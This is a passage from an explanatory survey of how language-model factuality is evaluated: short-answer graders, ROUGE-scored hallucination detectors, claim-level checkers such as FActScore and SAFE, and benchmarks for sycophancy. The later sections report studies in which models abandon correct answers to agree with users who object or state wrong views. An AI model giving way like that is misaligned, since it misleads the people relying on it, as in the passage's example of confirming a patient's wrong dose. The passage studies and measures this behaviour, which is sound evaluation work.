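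| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 28.3 | 83.7% |

Claude Opus 4 is the worst of the three models by F1 but the best by a wide margin under TruthfulQA's rule. F1 is the better guide to what a model knows, but the "wrong" column shows how often it will say something false. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a way to remove most of the difference. Its prompt tells the model that it is playing a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, so the results mostly reflect knowledge.

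### Where a grader draws the line

Because refusals count for so much, the grader has to distinguish them consistently from wrong answers. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses with the most inconsistent grades. Many of these responses hedged or claimed that the information did not exist. Under the revised instructions, a response that lists several candidate answers counts as not attempted unless it settles on one. A hedged answer that commits to a wrong candidate is marked incorrect.

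They also replaced a strict rule about numbers with an acceptable range for each question. A model that says 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019 is now marked correct, although the reference answer is 8,282. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Repeated grading finds answers that the grader marks inconsistently, but it would miss any that the grader gets wrong in the same way all ten times, and it doesn't measure agreement with people.

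Other papers differ in when they count an answer as "not attempted". *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that the original grader too often gave wrong answers this label, and tightened its instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the software recorded "not attempted" whenever the grader failed to return a valid grade, so a technical fault looked like caution by the model.

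The rules for extra information also differ. The grader in *SimpleQA Verified* ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference, while the one used for *Cortex* (2026) marks an answer incorrect if it adds a false claim. A response that names the right governor of Assam but gets the end of his term wrong passes only under the first rule. Only the second rule comes close to requiring everything in the response to be true.

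### What people have checked

The best-documented human check of SimpleQA tested its answer key. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that a third person answered 1,000 questions and matched the agreed answer on 94.4% of them. Half of the mismatches came from mistakes by that person or the grader and half from problems with the questions, so OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the data set was faulty.

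Haas and colleagues removed 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions left at one stage of their cleaning because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They had earlier favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Good models might all fail a question because its answer key is wrong, so making a benchmark harder in this way can increase the share of questions with faulty answers.

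Direct checks of graders on short answers are mostly small:

| Source | Human check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) | One annotator, 50 answers per model for each question type | 98–100% |
| *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) | 50 samples, separate from those used to write the rules | 92% on short answers |
| *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) | One annotator, 16 disagreements | 84% on whether the model abstained |

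The results suggest that comparing a short answer with a reliable reference is easy, and that deciding whether a model has declined to answer is harder. In 10 of the 16 disagreements about abstention, the judge marked an abstention where the annotator did not. This is consistent with the complaint about the SimpleQA grader, but a 10–6 split could easily be chance. If the reference is wrong, the judge and the annotator will agree in marking a true answer as false.

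### When a judge punishes true details

A judge can apply the wrong test even when the reference is correct. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two criteria in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains anything the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and a model answers "Canberra, where Parliament moved in 1927". The added detail is true but the reference doesn't support it, so the answer is a hallucination only under reference faithfulness.

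To see how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models to questions from TruthfulQA and two other data sets. One person labelled all of them for factual correctness and looked up claims that the references could not settle. A second person labelled 300, with a kappa of 0.81 between the two. Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers with a prompt for each criterion. These are some of the kappas with the human labels, averaged over the three models that wrote the answers:

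| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 99% of one model's answers as hallucinations, while humans labelled 51%. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt strictly, but the prompt specified the wrong property. Claude Opus 4.7 interpreted the same prompt more loosely and did well, so a researcher who had validated the prompt with one judge could not safely have switched to the other.

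Two further experiments support this explanation. When Valjakka and colleagues removed extra detail from a set of answers, the share of correct answers flagged as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. When they tested short and long versions of the prompts on GPT-5-mini, the criterion made a difference but the length did not. But a better prompt is not enough for every judge. With the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B began to miss most of the hallucinations in some sets of answers.

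An entailment model, which only checks whether the reference supports the answer, did worse than any of these judges, with an average kappa of 0.04. This type of model was among the best at checking summaries against a full article, but almost no answer follows from a one-word reference alone.

### Hallucination detectors scored with ROUGE

Researchers who rely on a poor grader can also misjudge other tools. A hallucination detector estimates whether an answer is wrong without using a reference, often from signs that the model is uncertain. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have used ROUGE to decide. A common rule labels an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 score against the reference is below 0.3.

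This rule penalises length. If an answer of L words contains the whole of a reference of m words, its score is

ROUGE-L F1 = 2m / (L + m)

With a two-word reference, any answer of 12 words or more scores below 0.3, even if it is correct. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, the cut-offs that agreed best with human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, and even those gave kappas below 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much this had distorted the evaluation of detectors. Its authors scored the same detectors twice, once with labels from ROUGE and once with labels from an LLM judge, on answers by a Llama and a Mistral model. These are the average AUCs over three sets of questions, where 0.5 is chance:

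| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model that wrote it. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times, and Eigenscore does something similar with the model's internal representations. The largest fall was in perplexity's score on one set of Mistral answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper's abstract gives this drop as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

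Two of these detectors did slightly better on Llama with the judge's labels, so the inflation was not universal. Switching from ROUGE labels to the judge's also changed which of the three detectors in the table looked best, from Eigenscore to semantic entropy on both models.

Length probably explains much of this. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector that flags long answers will agree with a grader that fails long answers, whether or not the answers are wrong. Duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, raised the AUC with ROUGE labels on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964. Length is still somewhat useful for detecting wrong answers, because they tended to be longer. In a test that used the judge's labels and gave the models five example answers first, the average length of Mistral's answers had an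 AUC of 0.713, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore.

The case against ROUGE depends partly on the judge being right. Three people labelled 200 of the Mistral answers, and the judge matched their labels much better than ROUGE did, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.57. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed. This is an efficient way to find out which is usually right, but it makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers. The sample also covers only one model and one set of questions, so the Llama results depend on labels from the judge that nobody had checked.

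## Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or medical explanation written by a model may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, and usually has no reference answer to compare it with. Most automatic checkers therefore split the text into short claims, look for evidence on each one, and report precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

### One paragraph through the pipeline

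Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist: "Ada Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist who won the Holm Medal in 1961 for her work on dyes. She later taught at Lund, where her lectures were the best in Europe. The university named a laboratory after her." Lindqvist studied dyes early in her career but won the medal for her work on plastics. The other checkable claims are true.

A checker that makes no mistakes first splits the sentences into claims. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the university" with "Lund University", and drops the opinion about her lectures. Five claims remain: she was a Swedish chemist, she won the medal in 1961, she won it for her work on dyes, she taught at Lund, and Lund named a laboratory after her. The checker searches for evidence on each, labels it supported or unsupported, and computes the score, which is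 4/5 or 80%. A single mistake at any step changes the result:

| Step | Mistake | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | "Won it for her work on dyes" becomes "worked on dyes", which is true | 5/5 = 100% |
| Make claims stand alone | "The university" stays unnamed, so no evidence matches | 3/5 = 60% |
| Drop what nobody can check | The opinion about her lectures stays in and finds no support | 4/6 = 67% |
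| Retrieve evidence | A search about her teaching finds only a painter of the same name | 3/5 = 60% |
| Label | The judge sees the medal and the year on a page and overlooks the reason | 5/5 = 100% |
| Aggregate | "Swedish chemist" counts three times, as "Swede", "chemist" and "scientist" | 6/7 = 86% |

If the retrieval and labelling mistakes both happen, the score is 80% again, although two of the five labels are wrong.

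Real checkers make similar mistakes. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) examined the claims extracted by SAFE, a checker described below. These included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about one museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place". *MedScore* (2025), which covers medical answers, treats such repeats as invalid because they can raise or lower a score. Song and colleagues' own checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, and three raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. That figure may overstate VeriScore's advantage, because the comparison left out SAFE's own filtering step.

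Missing context is harder to spot. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might reject it after finding that he opposes rules for AI. To test whether a claim is missing context that matters, they write a second version with all the context added, retrieve evidence for both versions, and check whether the verdict changes.

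Mistakes in splitting an answer into claims don't always change the score much. *VetScore* (2026), on a checker for veterinary answers, reviewed 120 text segments and found problems in 11. Correcting the faulty splits changed the score by an average of 0.006 over the whole sample.

### FActScore and its human labels

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) collected biographies of 183 people from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web. Each biography was split into claims automatically, and annotators corrected the split. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96% of claims, depending on the system.

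A system's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in its biographies, excluding refusals. Irrelevant claims count against the system, which matters most for PerplexityAI because it often copied off-topic material from its search results. Its score was 71.5%, but without the irrelevant claims it would have been about 85%.

The labels also depend on what Wikipedia covers. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims labelled unsupported, all made by ChatGPT about little-known people, and found support for three.

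Their automatic estimator retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the claim is true. Some versions add a second test, based on how probable the claim's words are given text from Wikipedia, and accept a claim only if it passes both. These are the scores from the four versions that use retrieval and a language model:

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
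|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama, both tests | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT, both tests | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the estimator's error as less than 2%. The error is that low only if you pick the best version for each system, which requires human labels. No single version is within two points of the human score for all three systems. Min and colleagues advise running two versions on any new model and reporting how well they correlate. The two versions correlated at 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, but this can't show that either one matches human scores.

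### When mistakes on single claims cancel

The error in a model's score is the difference between two kinds of mistake, each measured as a share of all claims:

estimated score − true score = wrongly accepted claims − wrongly rejected claims

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. One checker wrongly accepts 10 false claims and makes no other mistakes. It labels 90% of the claims correctly but gives the model a score of 70%. Another checker wrongly accepts 12 false claims and wrongly rejects 12 true ones. It labels only 76% of the claims correctly but gives the correct score of 60%.

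Similarly, in FActScore's results on ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT version with one test found unsupported claims better than the Llama version with two (an F1 of 0.80 against 0.71). But the ChatGPT version mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so it overestimated the score by 6.8 points, while the Llama version was off by 0.4.

A checker's mistakes may cancel out for one model but not for another. The second invented checker accepts 30% of false claims and rejects 20% of true ones. If 90 of a model's 100 claims are true, the checker wrongly accepts 3 and rejects 18, giving a score of 75% instead of 90%. This may be why the Llama version with two tests was accurate for the two weaker systems but ten points too low for PerplexityAI. Even when the mistakes cancel out, a reader can't rely on the checker to identify which claims are false.

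### SAFE and its re-examined disagreements

SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites them to stand alone, drops those irrelevant to the question, runs several searches for each remaining claim, and judges the claim from the results.

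*Long-form factuality in large language models* compared the automatic checker SAFE with the human labels from FActScore on about 16,000 claims and found 72% agreement. The researchers then relabelled 100 randomly chosen disagreements themselves, using Google Search. By these new labels, SAFE was right in 76 cases and the original annotators in 19. The paper concludes that such a checker can outperform human annotators.

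The result is good evidence that most of the disagreements were not SAFE's mistakes, but the design favoured SAFE in two ways. SAFE's own developers adjudicated the disagreements, and they used the same search engine as SAFE, while the original annotators had to judge whether Wikipedia supported a claim. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who followed the instructions correctly would be judged wrong.

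Nobody re-examined the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed. If all those labels were right, SAFE would be right on about 93% of claims and the annotators on about 77%. If they agreed on the wrong label for 10% of all claims, those figures would fall to about 83% and 67%. Shared mistakes lower both figures equally, so a sample of disagreements can show which is more accurate, but not how accurate either is.

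A later test, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was not limited to disagreements. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies. SAFE matched the majority label on 84% of claims and FActScore's estimator on 70%. The 84% is well below the 93% that SAFE would reach if every agreed label were right. Shared mistakes, errors in the new labels or differences between the samples could explain the gap. The paper's own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails, matched the labels on 89% of claims at about a seventh of SAFE's cost.

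### Measuring shared mistakes

To count shared mistakes, researchers need claims whose truth they know without relying on the raters. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) prepared 143 such claims for a test on long, AI-written research reports. They made 120 by inserting errors into real sentences, and hid all 143 among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields.

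The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%, so they must have let many of the planted errors pass. They then saw the verdicts and reasoning of an AI checker and could revise their labels. Before any revisions, the results were as follows:

| | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right | 44.8% | 16.1% |
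| Specialist wrong | 28.0% | 11.2% |

When claims were labelled only "supported" or "unsupported", the specialists and the checker agreed on 56% of them, and a fifth of the labels they agreed on were wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements would have shown that the checker was right more often than the specialists, but it would have missed every mistake they shared. The specialists corrected none of these shared mistakes in that round. Their accuracy reached 90.9% only after they had also reviewed the work of two stronger checkers. Ordinary claims may produce fewer shared mistakes than claims with errors planted to deceive.

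Huang and colleagues also re-examined cases where their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, disagreed with the labels in two older benchmarks. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact and from 82% to 93% on Factcheck-Bench. Some of the older labels were probably wrong, but re-examining only disagreements can raise a checker's estimated accuracy and never lower it.

### Newer checkers and expert labels

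Older checkers do badly on technical reports. On the benchmark from *DeepFact*, SAFE was right on 55.9% of claims and VeriScore on 52.5%, while marking everything "supported" would have scored about 59%. Both checkers rejected most of the supported claims, because short search excerpts seldom contain the evidence for a technical statement. DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents, reached 83.4%. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, since versions of it were used in the reviews that produced the benchmark's labels. VeriScore is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) ran it with GPT-5.

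An "unsupported" label often means only that the search found too little. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. We can use labels like these to test whether a judge reads the evidence correctly, but not whether the search found the right evidence, because the people and the judge see the same results.

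Grounding benchmarks avoid the search by supplying a document, as in summarisation. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) uses several LLM judges to decide whether the document supports everything in a long answer. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, chose new judges for it after testing them on 320 human-rated answers. The chosen judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, were right 76% and 72% of the time. People had accepted 79% of the answers, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right that often.

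Cheng and colleagues had selected the two judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, which penalises a judge that never rejects anything. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100. The published precision and recall imply that when GPT-5 rejected an answer, people agreed only 40% of the time. They also imply that the judges accepted about 70% of the answers on average, so they were stricter than people.

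In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), the judge was too lenient instead. It agreed with researchers 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not, so the share of claims it marked as supported was about 22 percentage points higher than theirs. The direction of a judge's bias therefore has to be measured separately for each task.

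Experts also differ in how strict they are. When experts checked claims for *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, their agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, for example whether the evidence justified "most" in a claim about what most states say. The benchmark's LLM judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 against labels settled by adjudication.

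In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) removed some of this ambiguity by fixing the date on which a claim had to be true and the websites that counted as evidence. Three professional annotators labelled 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They marked only a quarter of the claims as directly answering the question. All six language models tested as checkers were less accurate on these claims than on supplementary ones. A checker's overall accuracy can therefore overstate its accuracy on the claims that matter most.

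### True claims in a misleading answer

Precision doesn't penalise an answer for what it leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that contains no false statement but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Precision also favours short answers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

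SAFE's developers therefore added a measure of recall, which VeriScore also uses:

recall = supported claims / K, or 1 if there are at least K

The combined score, F1@K, is the usual F1 of precision and this recall.

For VeriScore, K is the median number of claims that the tested models make in answers of the same type. This penalises very short answers, but any true claim counts, however trivial. Suppose K is 20 and an answer makes ten claims, four of them false. Its precision is 0.6, its recall 0.3 and its F1@K 0.4. If the model adds ten trivial true claims, such as "Sweden is a country", precision, recall and F1@K all rise to 0.8, even though the answer still contains all four false claims.

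Neither measure detects answers that mislead through their choice of true statements. In the invented café example from the first section, the model truthfully told a user that many cafés make good money but left out the risk of failure. That answer has perfect precision, and adding more true statements about the pleasures of owning a café could raise its recall.

Detecting an omission requires some idea of what the answer should have contained. The judges for FACTS Grounding disqualify answers that are supported but too vague to meet the request, such as one that attributes a fall in revenue to unspecified "challenges". In the part of the FACTS suite that covers questions about images, people list the essential facts for each question, and a judge checks separately whether the answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything known. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini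 2.5 Pro (64.7% of answers against 58.8%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% against 67.7%). The coverage judge had a macro-F1 of 72 against human labels. Such lists are practical for questions like when a locomotive entered service, but for advice about a café, people would first have to agree on which risks the answer must mention.

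## Measuring sycophancy when there is a right answer

On factual questions, evaluators can measure sycophancy without listing what a good answer must contain. They use paired prompts to compare the model's answer to a neutral version of the question with its answer after the user states a view or objects.

### The flip rate and its control

The usual score is the flip rate:

flip rate = right answers that change to the user's wrong answer / answers that were right at first

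Models also change their answers when nobody objects, because their output is partly random. The evaluator therefore needs a control conversation that is the same up to the model's first answer but continues with a neutral request to answer again.

corrected flip rate = flip rate after the objection − rate of the same change in the control

In this invented case, the correction reverses the order of two models:

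| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 80 | 80 |
| Change to the user's answer after an objection | 28 (35%) | 24 (30%) |
| Make the same change when only asked again | 8 (10%) | 2 (2.5%) |
| Corrected flip rate | 25 points | 27.5 points |

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a control that deletes only the user's objection. On their longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection. They also found that models usually stick to an answer that is already in the conversation. A control that asks the question again in a new conversation would therefore overestimate how often answers change at random and overcorrect for it.

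A single reply per question can also mislead. If a model gives way in 20% of its replies to each question, an evaluator who looks only at the most likely reply will conclude that it never does. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies to each prompt for this reason.

### From invented biographies to "Are you sure?"

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) put invented biographies in their prompts, such as one quoted by Batzner and colleagues about a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. The test did not score answers against a known truth, so it measured whether models agreed with the user, not whether agreeing made them less accurate.

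In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants on free-text tasks. They examined whether the assistants matched users' views, gave way to their factual claims, or copied their mistakes. In one test, they challenged an assistant's answer with "Are you sure?"

In a related experiment by Laban and colleagues (2023), that challenge changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports that accuracy fell by only 17% on average, so many of the changed answers must have been wrong to begin with.

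### SycEval

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions. It paired each question with eight objections, four raised after the model answered and four raised in a new conversation before it answered. The weakest objection said only that the answer was wrong. Stronger ones successively added a claim of expertise, a justification, and an invented citation with an abstract. The objections argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

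An LLM judge, also GPT-4o, compared every response with the reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or erroneous. Erroneous responses were refusals and irrelevant replies, which the researchers left out of the analysis. They counted any change between correct and incorrect as sycophancy, and called it progressive if the model ended up right and regressive if it ended up wrong.

| Model | All changes | Progressive | Regressive |
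|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.5% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57.4% | 39.1% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4% |

*SycEval* classed 58% of responses as sycophantic, but three quarters of those were progressive, meaning the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. Gemini looks most sycophantic in the first column and least sycophantic in the last. The last column is a share of all responses, including those that followed a wrong first answer, so it isn't a flip rate, and a model can score low on it because it had few right answers to lose. *SycEval* also had no control for repetition, so some of the progressive changes may be mistakes that the model would have fixed if simply asked again.

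The human check covered only 20 algebra answers, labelled by a mathematics undergraduate, and 20 medical answers, labelled by a doctor. Even if the judge had matched all 20 labels in a subject, its true accuracy could have been as low as about 84%. The labellers also judged only whether each answer was correct, not whether the changes were sycophantic.

A judge's errors about correctness matter more when the score depends on two labels. If a judge is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its labels will show a change in 9.5% of cases where nothing changed. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge tends to repeat its mistake when it labels the same answer again. But one wrong label on a first answer affects all eight comparisons based on it.

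### Why the same flip can have different causes

Software can usually detect whether an answer changed, but determining why is much harder because the cause could be sycophancy, reasonable updating, low confidence or a quirk of the prompt.

An objection is some evidence that the answer is wrong, since people who object are sometimes right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore describes factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. Bayes' rule gives the justified amount when there are two possible answers:

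new odds on the first answer = old odds / strength of the objection

The strength of an objection is how many times more likely the user is to object if the user is right than if the model is right. Suppose it is 3. A model that is 60% confident (odds of 1.5) should drop to 33% confidence and switch answers. A model that is 95% confident (odds of 19) should drop only to 86% and keep its answer. *BASIL* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to build sycophancy metrics that don't need a reference answer. But in ordinary conversations, nobody knows how strong an objection is.

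A simpler approach is to control what evidence the user provides. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between flips where the model abandons a right answer although the user has offered no new information, and flips where it corrects a wrong answer after the user provides relevant evidence. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports four flip rates, one for each combination of a right or wrong first answer from the model and a right or wrong opinion from the user. *SycEval*'s strongest objections, which include an invented abstract, are hard to classify this way because a model that accepts the abstract may have been deceived rather than sycophantic.

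To study confidence, Huang and Zhang asked models about each moral dilemma 21 times. The effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger when a model's own answers were clearly split than when all 21 agreed. But low confidence doesn't explain the whole effect, because in the three models that this opinion moved most, about half of the total came from dilemmas on which all 21 answers had agreed, since there were so many of them.

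Their arithmetic problems have known answers, and two models behaved very differently on them. Under most of the objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a new calculation in 70 to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% in the control, and most of these replies ended with the right answer. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A flip rate that counts every change would make both models look sycophantic.

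A model can also flip its answer because the prompt mentions the wrong option, even if nobody endorses it. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025), adding a user's wrong opinion cut the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 75% to 41%. The author then mentioned the wrong option in an unrelated context, for example by naming a shop "Answer A". Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 68% when the shop had a neutral name, so repeating the option's name lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Subtracting this, and one more point for the extra text, leaves about 22 of the original 34 points. That estimate comes from one model and assumes that the effects are additive.

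Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem with instructions about the format of the reply. Moving the instruction from the objection to the question made one model give way 19 points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. They advise benchmark authors to check that the prompts they compare name the same answer and put instructions in the same place, and to report changes towards the truth separately from changes away from it.

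The type of objection can also change how models rank. On the moral dilemmas, Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation (−0.01) between how far ten models moved when a user stated an opposing opinion and how far they moved when a user merely disputed the answer. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points, while a mild challenge moved it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22.

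### Does anyone perceive it as sycophancy?

The five ways of measuring sycophancy that Batzner and colleagues identified are based on:

- invented user personas
- direct questions such as "Are you sure?"
- misleading keywords
- misleading text about an image
- LLM judges

Batzner and colleagues consider the lack of data on human perception a serious gap, because sycophancy means behaviour intended to win approval. The one study with human raters had them assess overall performance. Batzner and colleagues also point out that "Are you sure?" tests are hard to distinguish from ordinary robustness tests, and that persona tests may count legitimate personalisation as sycophancy.

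Benchmark authors can give the score a more modest name. Batzner and colleagues suggest "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for tests that don't measure human perception. Authors can also collect the missing ratings. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* provides a validated questionnaire that both people and LLM judges can use, although its developers designed it for conversations without a right answer.

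Defenders of a sycophancy score based on accuracy can also argue that human perception is the wrong standard for factual questions. A model that confirms a patient's wrong dose does the same harm whether or not anyone notices flattery. People often prefer sycophantic answers, and someone who reads only one response can't know what the model would have told a neutral user. This is a good defence of a score that claims to measure only lost accuracy, but it doesn't justify calling the cause sycophancy, because low confidence or a badly placed instruction could produce the same score.

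### Easy and hard labels

Two studies from 2026 show how much human agreement depends on what raters have to label. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) asked five models questions about images and had a user assert a wrong answer. For each model, it kept only the questions the model had first answered correctly. Two LLM judges labelled the responses, and a third settled disagreements. Three authors then labelled 200 responses without seeing the judges' labels or each other's.

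In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge and the experts chose among four outcomes for the model's claim after a challenge: maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced. They also marked explicit apologies. These are the kappas from both studies, with ranges where there were several pairs of raters:

| Label | Judge and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|
| Images: final answer is sycophantic | 0.90–0.93 | 0.86–0.87 |
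| Images: reasoning is sycophantic | 0.83–0.92 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Images: type of drift in the reasoning | 0.28–0.48 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Disagreement: explicit apology | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Disagreement: claim kept or dropped | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Disagreement: four outcomes for the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The raters in the image study saw the correct answer, the user's wrong answer and both of the model's answers, so they could label the final answer mostly by comparing them. To label the type of drift, they had to decide where the reasoning first went wrong, for example in reading the image or in accepting the user's belief. These kappas are low, and they are also imprecise because each is based on only about 50 to 70 responses.

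The high kappas also apply only to the judges' combined verdict. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that settled disagreements, on its own labelled the reasoning sycophantic in 70% of GPT-5.4 mini's responses but only 31% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The other two judges averaged 43% and 46% for the same two models. A researcher who used Gemini alone would have reported a large difference between two models that the other judges rated about the same.

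In the disagreement study, when both experts chose the same one of the four outcomes, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time, a weakness that the kappas for those outcomes do not show. Merging the outcomes into "kept" and "dropped" raised this to 85.2%. The four separate labels are therefore a poor basis for comparing models.

A judge must also not mistake politeness for a change of answer, since models kept their original claim in 59% of responses that contained an explicit apology.

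### A bet between two people

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, avoided both objections and LLM judges by presenting each question as a bet. The user says he and a friend gave different answers and asks who wins. The model replies "You" or "Friend". The user is right in half of the prompts, so a model with no preference should name him half the time, even if it makes some mistakes. The researchers used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, varied who spoke first, and sent each prompt 50 times. The table gives the percentage of replies that named the user as the winner. The last row is the average of the four above it and should be 50.

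| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, mentioned first | 81.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| User right, mentioned last | 83.9 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 99.0 |
| User wrong, mentioned first | 2.0 | 4.9 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| User wrong, mentioned last | 4.8 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Average | 43.1 | 45.3 | 53.0 | 56.1 |

GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. All four sided with the user more often when the prompt gave the user's answer last. This order nearly doubled the share of the user's wrong answers that Gemini accepted, so a test that always put the user's opinion last would exaggerate Gemini's sycophancy. In a control with two friends and no stake for the user, Gemini and Mistral still favoured the friend whose answer came last.

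The bet also means that the model can't agree with the user without ruling against someone else. To test whether this mattered, Ben Natan and Tsur removed the bet and compared "Am I right?" with "Is my friend right?". The preference for the friend disappeared in both Claude and Mistral.

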